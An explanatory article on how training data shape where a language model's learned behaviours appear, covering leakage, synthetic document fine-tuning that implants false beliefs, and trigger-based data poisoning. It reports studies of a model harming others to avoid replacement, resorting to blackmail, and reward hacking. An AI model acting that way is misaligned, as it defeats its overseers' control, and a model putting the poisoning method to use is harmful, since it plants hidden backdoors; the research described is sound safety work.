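# How training data decide when a language model shows a learned behaviour

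## Background: how a model learns a behaviour and its conditions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers build an assistant in two stages. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts books, web pages, code and conversations well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, from a forum argument to a textbook. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers users' requests, mostly through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data.

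Most of what developers teach in post-training should apply only some of the time. An assistant should refuse some requests and grant others, write code when the task calls for it, and contradict users only when they have a fact wrong. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a product or an experiment also often wants a tone, habit or belief to appear in only one setting. The conditions for a behaviour are harder to infer from training examples than the behaviour itself.

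### Demonstrations and rewards

Post-training by demonstration, usually called supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of a prompt x and a reply y that the model should give. Training makes that reply more probable given that prompt, by lowering the loss

L(x, y) = − Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where π is the model's probability, y_t is the token at position t in the reply, and the terms after the bar are the prompt and the reply so far. The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every token of the example reply a probability of one. At each step the training program works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then nudges all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. No other prompt appears anywhere in the formula.

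Reinforcement learning needs no example replies. The model writes its own replies to the training prompts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares this objective with that of supervised fine-tuning. Both contain the term log π(y | x), the log probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning takes the replies from a fixed outside source, while reinforcement learning samples them from the current model and multiplies each reply's term by a coefficient. The coefficient depends on the reply's reward relative to other replies to the same prompt, and is usually negative for a wrong answer.

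Replies written by the model being trained are called on-policy data. Reinforcement learning on these replies can only strengthen behaviours that already have some probability, because a reply the model never produces cannot earn a reward. Training on demonstrations does not have this limit and can make the model more likely to give a reply it would almost never have written.

### How training on one prompt changes replies to others

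The same parameters produce the reply to every prompt, so a change made for one prompt acts on all of them. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example alters a model's predictions on others. In the simplest case, a reply of a single token, one training step on the pair (x, y) changes the log-probabilities at some other prompt x′ by roughly

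Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ − η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the step size. G is the gap between the model's prediction at x and the example reply; as the model learns the example, the gap shrinks, and so does the push. K measures how similar the two prompts are to the network, meaning how much a parameter change that affects its predictions for one also affects its predictions for the other. K is the important term for predicting where a behaviour will appear, and it need not match a person's idea of which prompts are alike. A accounts for the constraint that the probabilities at x′ sum to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the equation to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. It simplifies the problem by analysing only the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

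Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tested this account on models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He fine-tuned them on sets of 5,000 examples from public collections of assistant replies and tracked the probability of 14 kinds of reply to 500 of the training prompts. Rewordings of the example reply became more likely early in training and less likely later. Ungrammatical strings became steadily less likely. The correct reply to a different training question became more likely throughout training, even though it did not answer the prompt and had never been paired with it. Ren hypothesises that this explains one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with a phrase it learned for another.

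How much fine-tuning harms a model's performance on other tasks depends partly on which model wrote the training replies, and when. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task (following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic) and measured how much their accuracy fell on others. Accuracy fell more with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, whether the replies came from a larger model or were correct replies that the model itself had written before training began. The drop was substantially smaller when the model generated new replies at the start of each pass through the data.

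Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that many different policies solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to end at one close to the original model. A policy here is a rule that assigns probabilities to replies for each prompt. In their toy version, a small network classifies handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. A quadratic curve fitted this relation with an R² of 0.96 in the toy version and 0.71 in the language-model experiments. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on the choice of replies rather than the algorithm. These experiments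 measured lost accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a new behaviour appears in the wrong place.

### Expression rate, triggers and leakage

A model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can produce a behaviour on one try and not on the next. The useful measure is therefore the expression rate, written P(behaviour | context), which is the share of sampled replies in a given kind of context that show the behaviour.

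Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer legal questions in formal prose, then finds formal prose in 95% of its answers to legal questions and 40% of its answers about cooking. The legal topic is a trigger, a feature of the prompt that raises the expression rate of a learned behaviour. The formal answers about cooking are leakage, meaning expression outside the conditions the developer intended. To judge how bad the leakage is, the developer also needs the rate before fine-tuning. If the original model wrote 35% of its cooking answers formally, fine-tuning added only 5 percentage points.

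The formality can spread beyond legal questions because the training examples fit more than one rule. Suppose the training set held 500 legal questions, each with a formal answer. Those examples fit the rule "be formal about law", but they fit "always be formal" equally well. If the questions all happened to run to several sentences, they also fit "be formal when the prompt is long". All these rules predict the same replies on the training set, so the loss does not favour the one the developer intended. Adding 5,000 more examples of the same sort would not change this.

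Post-training data show that a behaviour should occur but rarely specify "the full boundary of when", according to *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies this as the main difference from ordinary shortcut learning, where a classifier relies on an irrelevant feature but the right answer is usually well defined. In post-training, the boundary depends on what the model already favours and on unplanned regularities in the data. The paper reports effects of these regularities in both commercial and open models.

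### The model as a mixture of policies

One way to reason about these competing rules is to treat the model as a blend of them. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, start from an idealised model of the form

π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y | x).

Each π_i is a conditional policy, which may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Its weight w_i lies between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The model behaves as if it drew one policy at random before each reply and then followed it. The expression rate in any context is therefore the weighted average of the policies' rates in that context. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that training may change the weights without changing the policies, which would change how often the model follows each policy.

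They make this suggestion about reinforcement learning. If the policies are held fixed and each has a score s_i and a weight w_i proportional to e^(s_i), gradient ascent on the expected reward changes s_i at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄), where r_i is the policy's average reward on the training prompts and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Any policy with less than the best reward eventually loses all its weight. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with more weight gains weight relative to the other for as long as some worse policy survives. A policy's behaviour on prompts outside the training set does not affect r_i, so it has no effect on the outcome.

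To test the idea, Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built a mixture, using Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They placed each of 375 multiple-choice questions under two labels, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B", and wrote a reply by each of two characters to every labelled question. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Every reply opens with the character's name, so the share of replies that begin "I am Alice" directly measures how often the model expresses Alice's policy. After supervised fine-tuning on the 1,500 transcripts, the model replied as each character about half the time.

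Then they ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. Alice's share rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions. Training under label B had the reverse effect. The model still answered the same questions under the label used in training, so it had not lost the ability to answer them.

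A variant that used years instead of letters is perhaps more worrying for developers who hope to fix problems as they appear. Each of its three policies answered questions labelled up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused anything later. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions moved the model mostly to the policy with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the one with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

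Barzdukas and colleagues call these set-ups small and synthetic, and they built the mixture in themselves. A real network contains no list of policies with a weight beside each. Training can also alter a policy, merge two or teach a new one. The formula is an approximation, useful for asking which rules a data set rewards and which it does not rule out.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a related account of how models learn from demonstrations. They propose that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training narrows down which character the assistant is. In their formal statement, each training pair is evidence that adds weight to hypotheses about the assistant that predict the reply and takes weight from those that predict the opposite. They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind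 of bad example leads to broad harmful behaviour. They are unsure how complete the account is, and they do not claim that post-training teaches nothing new.

### A worked example

Taken literally, updating on evidence means applying Bayes's rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed reply under that hypothesis, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

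Let rule A be "always show the behaviour" and rule B be "show the behaviour only after the cue". Before training, A has weight 0.9 and B has 0.1 because A is simpler. Every training example that contains the cue also shows the behaviour. Both rules predict the behaviour equally well in these examples, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however many such examples the model sees.

The next example has no cue and an ordinary reply. Rule A gives that reply a probability of 0.05, and rule B gives it 0.95. Multiplying each rule's weight by its probability gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for A and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for B, so B's weight becomes 0.095 / 0.140, or about 68%. A second such example raises it to about 98%. The last column of the table gives the weighted average for prompts without the cue.

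| Training data | Weight of A | Weight of B | Expression rate without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cued examples only, in any number | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| The same, plus one uncued ordinary reply | 32% | 68% | 34% |
| The same, plus two uncued ordinary replies | 2% | 98% | 7% |

If every training example contains the cue, the model shows the behaviour almost everywhere, even without the cue, and the training loss does not reveal this. A counterexample is an example that shows where the behaviour should not appear. Two counterexamples are enough to restrict the behaviour, which no number of cued examples could do.

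Real fine-tuning is less clear-cut, because each example moves the parameters by a small step rather than a full Bayesian update, and far more than two rules are possible. A counterexample also counts only against the rules it contradicts. If the cued prompts are all long and the uncued ones all short, the data fit "do it when the prompt is long" as well as rule B. A better counterexample keeps the wording, length and format of the cued prompts and changes only the condition that should determine the behaviour.

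Murray and colleagues tried something close to this with the data behind Tülu 3, an open model with a published training set. About 250 examples in the set ask when someone invented a thing he did not invent, and the replies deny the claim. The trained model also denied true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models on data that also included questions about true claims, with correct answers, the models denied true claims less often and still rejected over 90% of the false ones.

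## Choosing the kind of text: documents or demonstrations

A developer who wants a model to answer legal questions formally could write 500 demonstrations of such answers, or write articles, manuals and news reports describing an assistant that is formal about law and relaxed about everything else. Both kinds of text train the model through the same loss. Demonstrations show the behaviour without stating when it applies, so the model has to infer that. A document can state the conditions, but the model still has to learn to behave as described.

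Synthetic document fine-tuning means training a model on machine-written texts that take a claim or a character trait for granted. Much of the research on it uses false claims about the world, because the original model would rarely assert them, so any change is easy to see.

### From a claim to a trained model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Believe It or Not*. One of their test claims is that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They first expand the claim into a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The description settles questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

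A language model then lists types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and generates ideas for documents of each type. It writes the documents, then criticises and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $80 per claim with the model that Slocum and colleagues mostly used.

They mix these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train Llama 3.3 70B, an open assistant model, to predict the text as it would in pre-training. Each synthetic document opens with a fixed tag, which they exclude from the loss so that the model learns what follows the tag without learning to produce it.

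Testing starts with direct questions about the claim, then moves on to tasks where the claim matters but the prompt doesn't mention it. For the cake claim, these tasks might include writing software for a smart oven, explaining safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature.

The indirect tests matter because their results depend on different features of the data than the results of direct questions do. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the description. Using more prompts made little difference to performance on direct questions but greatly improved it on indirect ones, so a developer who tested only direct questions could conclude that paraphrases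 were good enough. It also helped when documents were consistent with the invented setting and when they restated the claim plainly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, had no strong effect.

### How deeply the beliefs hold

In this research a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, usually one per model, and grouped them by how strongly they contradict what the model had already learned. Some concern events after the model's training data end, so nothing in those data contradicts them. Others are false versions of earlier events, or technical errors that sound plausible, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane. The last group consists of blatant falsehoods like the inverse cube law.

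The study compared documents with a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and with AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites single associations directly in the parameters. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The claims carried over to indirect tasks with both prompts and documents, so those tests alone could not distinguish the two methods.

Prompted models and models trained on documents responded differently to pressure. The researchers told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the errors in a passage built on the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and often argued for it with details from the invented setting, though they gave up some of the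 blatant falsehoods.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when instructed to look for contradictions. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs. If so, future training could make implanted beliefs less stable.

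They also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether it represents a statement as true. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But this also happened with prompted models, which had dropped the claims under pressure, so this result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

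A stricter test put 20 false and 20 true claims into one Llama 3.1 8B model and trained probes specifically to tell true claims from false ones, including the implanted claims. The probes then classified claims left out of their training. They identified most of the false ones but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. When a probe classifies an implanted claim as false, that does not prove the model disbelieves it, since the probe may rely on quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

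Beliefs in blatant falsehoods were the most brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that relied on it. With a claim like this, whether the model shows the trained belief depends on the form of the question. A developer can partly predict the problem before training from the probability that the original model gives to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained a good deal of the variation in success, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own rating of the claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

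### Effects on other beliefs

An implanted claim can also turn up in answers to questions that aren't about it. One set of synthetic documents described strong trial results and unanimous approval for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, though its real approval was controversial. A model trained on such documents may bring up Relyvrio as an example when asked how the American drug regulator evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases in general. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on the synthetic documents alone mentioned the subject of their implanted claim much more often than the original model did. Mixing in web pages reduced this leakage, and adding the opening tag reduced it further, with little loss of belief, but neither change eliminated it.

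Their explanation for the tag's effect is that without a tag, the model sees thousands of documents that start with the same subject and learns to bring that subject up. With a tag, it can learn to bring the subject up only after the tag, while the rest of each document still teaches it the claim. So a model's belief in a claim is partly separate from its tendency to mention it, and a developer can make the mentions conditional without weakening the belief.

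Related beliefs do not always change with the implanted one. In informal tests on two small Llama 3 models, the 3-billion-parameter model's related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but its unrelated beliefs shifted too. The 8-billion-parameter model's unrelated beliefs were steadier. Its belief in a false baking claim rose by 38 percentage points, but its belief in the claim's consequences hardly changed.

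In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) also found that models trained in the usual way, on documents about one false claim, became worse at telling real entities from fictional ones. They asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional entities was real, and compared the probabilities the models gave to "real" for the two groups.

In the same paper, Sutradhar and Roger test a way to make a model's beliefs conditional on its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false claims, each document preceded by a system prompt with its claim in a marked field. Then they put new claims in the field and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

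To keep the field from affecting everything, the researchers added ordinary requests in which it was absent, empty or filled with an irrelevant claim, each paired with the original model's answer. They also included documents about true claims, so that the field would not signal that what follows is false. With the smallest of three training step sizes, the model treated the training claims as true only when they appeared in the field. With the two larger sizes, it came to treat them as true without the field too.

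This model kept most of its ability to tell real entities from invented ones, but its beliefs were shallower. It gave way to sceptical users more often than models trained on a single claim did, and in practical tasks it was more likely to name the prompt as its source.

### Documents that warn against their own claims

A clear warning in synthetic documents does not reliably prevent a model from learning their false claims. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice saying that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims. Attributing the documents to "Makebelievistan" did no better. Yet when the researchers showed models the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy,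 the models easily detected the notice and classified the content as false.

*Negation Neglect* (May 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Fine-tuning on documents that repeatedly called fabricated claims false raised the model's rate of belief in those claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Putting the same documents in its prompt did not have this effect. The remedy was to put the negation inside the claim, so that a document said an event did not happen instead of describing the event and denying it in a separate sentence. The problem also extends to behaviours, so a developer cannot safely teach a model what to avoid by training it on bad examples with warnings attached.

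One possible reason is the form of the loss. Suppose a warning precedes the sentence "cakes bake best at 450°F". Training makes that sentence more probable after the warning, and can do so by making it more probable everywhere. If the claim never appears without a warning, nothing in the data penalises this broader change, just as when every training example contains the cue. The sentence "cakes do not bake best at 450°F" avoids this problem because training makes the denial itself more probable.

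Framing the training text as role-play did keep the model from adopting false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained on chats in which a system prompt gave the false facts, labelled them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. The same instruction at the top of a document only weakened the belief. They suggest that a chat, unlike a warning on a document, gives the model a role to play, and that training changes how it plays the role but not its ordinary truthful answers.

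### Linking traits through documents

Documents can also describe how an AI system behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about whether Claude, Anthropic's assistant, tends to exploit flaws in the way its work is scored. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it. After training, the models exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents. Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

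Other effects stay hidden until later training. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, invented three characters, each with a pair of traits. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. For each character they wrote 1,000 documents in six styles, from encyclopedia entries to novel excerpts, and mixed them with educational web text. They trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict this text.

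At first the models' behaviour barely changed, and neither model showed the second trait of any pair. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 demonstrations of the first trait alone, such as answers naming the owl as a favourite animal. After this, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies to questions designed to bring it out. For example, a model given only demonstrations of explaining science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships lapse. Models that received the same demonstrations without the documents never showed the second trait.

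The links also formed chains. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both whisky and the rubber-duck style. After demonstrations of the rubber-duck style alone, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of replies to relevant questions. In the other two chains, the rates for the third trait were 71% and 100%. Someone searching the training data would find no document connecting the whisky advice to the style that triggered it.

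This fits the persona selection model, in which the documents establish a character with both traits and demonstrations of one trait count as evidence that the assistant is that character. Even without further training, system prompts that asked Qwen for only the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of replies, which suggests an easy way to look for hidden links before fine-tuning. Training the model against the second trait beforehand kept that trait at 0%, but only because the researchers knew which trait to target.

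Demonstrations of similar but different traits, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, brought out the second trait in at most 10% of replies. This selectivity is somewhat less impressive because the instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents included the rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. Ordinary text rarely states such rules, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form in realistic pre-training data.

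### What each kind of text does best

Researchers can also use the mechanism behind these accidental links deliberately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to control what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. The demonstrations expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The researchers first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical demonstrations. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone produced weaker versions of both effects.

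Documents and demonstrations also complemented each other in a more serious test, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. The documents explained how the model should think about its own replacement, and the demonstrations were short conversations consistent with that guidance. Training on both cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to these results. Demonstrations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14% respectively. Training on far more of these demonstrations also brought Qwen3-32B's rate close to zero, so the documents may matter most when demonstrations are scarce.

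Anthropic has used this approach on released models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that the company trains Claude on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about its constitution, a text setting out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. In one experiment, training on such documents and stories reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, most of them small or mid-sized.

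The same researchers compared the two formats by turning each document into a question and an answer with almost the same content. Training on documents was better at teaching the model what the constitution contains and led it to invent fewer details. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn to take in facts from documents during pre-training, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

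Slocum and colleagues complicate this explanation. When they taught a model false facts through chats, belief was weaker than with documents if they trained only on the assistant's words, as is usual, but equally strong if they also trained on the user's words. Documents may therefore work better partly because the model learns to predict more of the text. Training on conversations can also affect beliefs beyond the subject of the conversations. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations, whose political shift was weaker on less closely related questions but still affected a task measuring gender bias.

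Demonstrations work better for teaching conduct in a particular kind of situation, but their content matters a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up an opportunity to do harm. The rate of harmful behaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set, in which the assistant advised users facing their own dilemmas, worked equally well and gave better results on a broader assessment. In these demonstrations the assistant explains its reasons, much as a document would.

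A model trained on documents about itself also may not apply the description to itself. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. High-quality demonstrations did not close this gap, and it persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who asks only about the named character will overestimate how much the documents have changed the assistant.

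Researchers also use documents to test a model's motives, by giving it a false belief about its situation and watching what it does. For example, a model that believes nobody is testing it may behave differently from one that suspects a test. Sutradhar and Roger hoped that putting such beliefs in the prompt would remove the need for a separate training run for each one. In their first trials, the method did not clearly work better than writing the same text in an ordinary system prompt. They recommend it for research but not for deployed models.

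Anthropic researchers have also combined documents with reinforcement learning to build models with hidden quirks, which teams of auditors then try to uncover. Leakage can spoil these exercises. Slocum and colleagues found that models often revealed an implanted belief when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, probably because the synthetic documents had repeatedly described the claim as surprising.

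## Deciding how much data to use

To implant claims with synthetic documents, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 when they trained a model on a single claim, but only 200 to 500 per claim for the model that takes its claims from the system prompt. A similarly small number of examples can also have accidental effects, as the invention questions in Tülu 3's data did.

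### Count, repetition and share

"Amount of data" can mean the number of distinct examples, the number of times the model sees each one, or their share of everything it trains on. If all the examples are about equally long, the three are related by

r = N · E / M,

where r is the share, N is the number of distinct examples, E is the number of passes over them (often called epochs), and M is the total number of examples the model processes, counting repeats. Suppose a developer mixes 500 formal legal answers, each seen four times, with 18,000 ordinary examples seen once. The legal answers then make up 2,000 of 20,000 examples, or 10%. Adding 20,000 more ordinary examples halves the share but leaves the count and the repetition unchanged. Writing 500 more legal answers and making two passes instead of four doubles the count but leaves the share at 10%.

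Each quantity could matter for a different reason. Distinct examples differ in their accidental features, so they exclude some of the narrower rules a model might learn. For example, 500 copies of one question about a lease fit the rule "be formal about leases", but 500 varied legal questions exclude it. Repeating an example pushes the model towards the same reply each time, with diminishing effect. The examples' share of the training data affects how much other training comes between exposures to them, and how much the model gains by learning them instead of something else.

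### How one text spreads to other prompts

Training a language model on a single text just a few times can change its answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They named it priming, after the psychological effect in which one experience influences a person's response to a later one.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate most of their 1,320 short texts. The last sentence of each text contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts to invented stories to randomly shuffled words. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on each text, so every condition took 1,320 runs. In each run, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches (a batch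 is the group of examples used for a single parameter update). The other examples came from Wikipedia or a public set of instructions and replies.

After training, they measured how much more likely the keyword had become, both in its own text and after other prompts on the same theme:

S_mem = P_after(k | C) / P_before(k | C)

S_prime = average over j of [ P_after(k | T_j) / P_before(k | T_j) ]

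Here k is the keyword, C is the text leading up to it, and the T_j are the other prompts. P_before and P_after are the model's probabilities before and after training. S_mem measures memorisation and S_prime measures priming. A score of 1 means training changed nothing.

One text makes odd claims about hurricanes and then says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also used the word to describe sand and human skin. Priming also occurred for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, but it was much weaker.

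The priming score is a ratio, so it can be high even when the leakage is small in absolute terms. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 and still almost never appears, so a developer also needs the expression rate.

Sun and colleagues compared eight properties of the texts, including length, readability and the model's overall loss, to see which best predicted priming. The best predictor was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in a text before training on it. Texts usually caused priming when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and caused very little when it was higher. The pattern held for two sizes of PaLM 2, an older Google model, and for the open models Gemma and Llama.

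The relation between keyword probability and priming persisted when the researchers spaced out the exposures, showing the model a text once every K batches, with K ranging from 1 to 50. With one exposure every 20 batches, three exposures were enough for the relation to appear in PaLM 2 XS, the smaller of the two versions. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it produced a much weaker relation.

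One possible explanation is that a surprising word requires a bigger change to the model. To predict a word with near certainty, the model must raise its probability a hundred-thousandfold if it starts at 10⁻⁵, but only tenfold if it starts at 10⁻¹. In Ren and Sutherland's equation, a surprising word makes the gap between prediction and example larger, so the effect on other prompts may be larger too. If this were the whole explanation, priming and memorisation should rise together during training. Over the first five updates they did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues do not explain the mechanism.

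### Reducing the spread

If surprise causes priming, making the keyword less surprising should reduce priming. Sun and colleagues tested this on the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. They had Gemini rewrite each text to keep the same facts but add more explanation and introduce a closely related word before the keyword. The keyword became far more probable in the rewritten texts, and the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B. The models still memorised the original text.

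Besides changing the keyword's probability, rewriting makes the text longer and adds related words. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing their method with ordinary paraphrases and with added text spelling out the claim's logical consequences. Neither reduced priming as much as their method did. This complements Slocum and colleagues' finding that models adopt plausible claims more firmly. Text that leads up to a strange claim gradually may be less likely to affect other answers.

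The other remedy changes the update rather than the text. After training, the researchers reset the parameters that had changed most, the top 8%, to their earlier values and kept the rest of the changes. In PaLM 2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while memorisation largely survived and the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results in Gemma and Llama were similar. Dropping only the top 4% had a mild effect. The researchers found this method by accident and cannot explain why it works, particularly since keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both memorisation and priming.

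These models are old and mostly small, and published tests of either remedy on current models are hard to find. The 10⁻³ threshold is therefore best treated as a reason to check surprising words in the training text, not as a safe limit. Single-word priming also differs from the spread of a habit such as formality, which can't be measured with one keyword.

### When the number of examples matters most

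For a simple response to a rare trigger, the number of examples can matter far more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tested whether an attacker who poisons a model, by planting harmful examples in someone else's training data, would need more of those examples as models and data sets grew.

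"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch with three runs of each configuration. Larger models were given proportionally more ordinary text. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behaviour, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on the standard amount of text for its size.

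The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The amount of ordinary data had little effect on how often the trigger worked, which depended mainly on the number of triggered examples. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by something similar, probably in part because the training data included contrasting examples without the trigger.

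This is likely because the ordinary data hardly conflict with the new response. If a phrase never occurs in ordinary examples, those examples give the model no evidence about what should follow it, though they may still alter the response indirectly through shared parameters. Legal questions are a harder case, because an ordinary data set may contain many of them, each with an informal answer.

A 6.9-billion-parameter model that learned to switch from English to German after a trigger needed more triggered examples in total when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may need a certain number of successive updates, not just a certain number of examples. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the response, at a rate that depended on how the triggered examples had been mixed in.

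Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether responses learned in pre-training survive realistic post-training. An accidental cue can still cause harm even if it appears in only a tiny share of the data.

### When the share matters most

Factual knowledge can behave differently. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, and its wording and sentence order changed each time it appeared. The researchers then tested whether the models could complete sentences about these facts.

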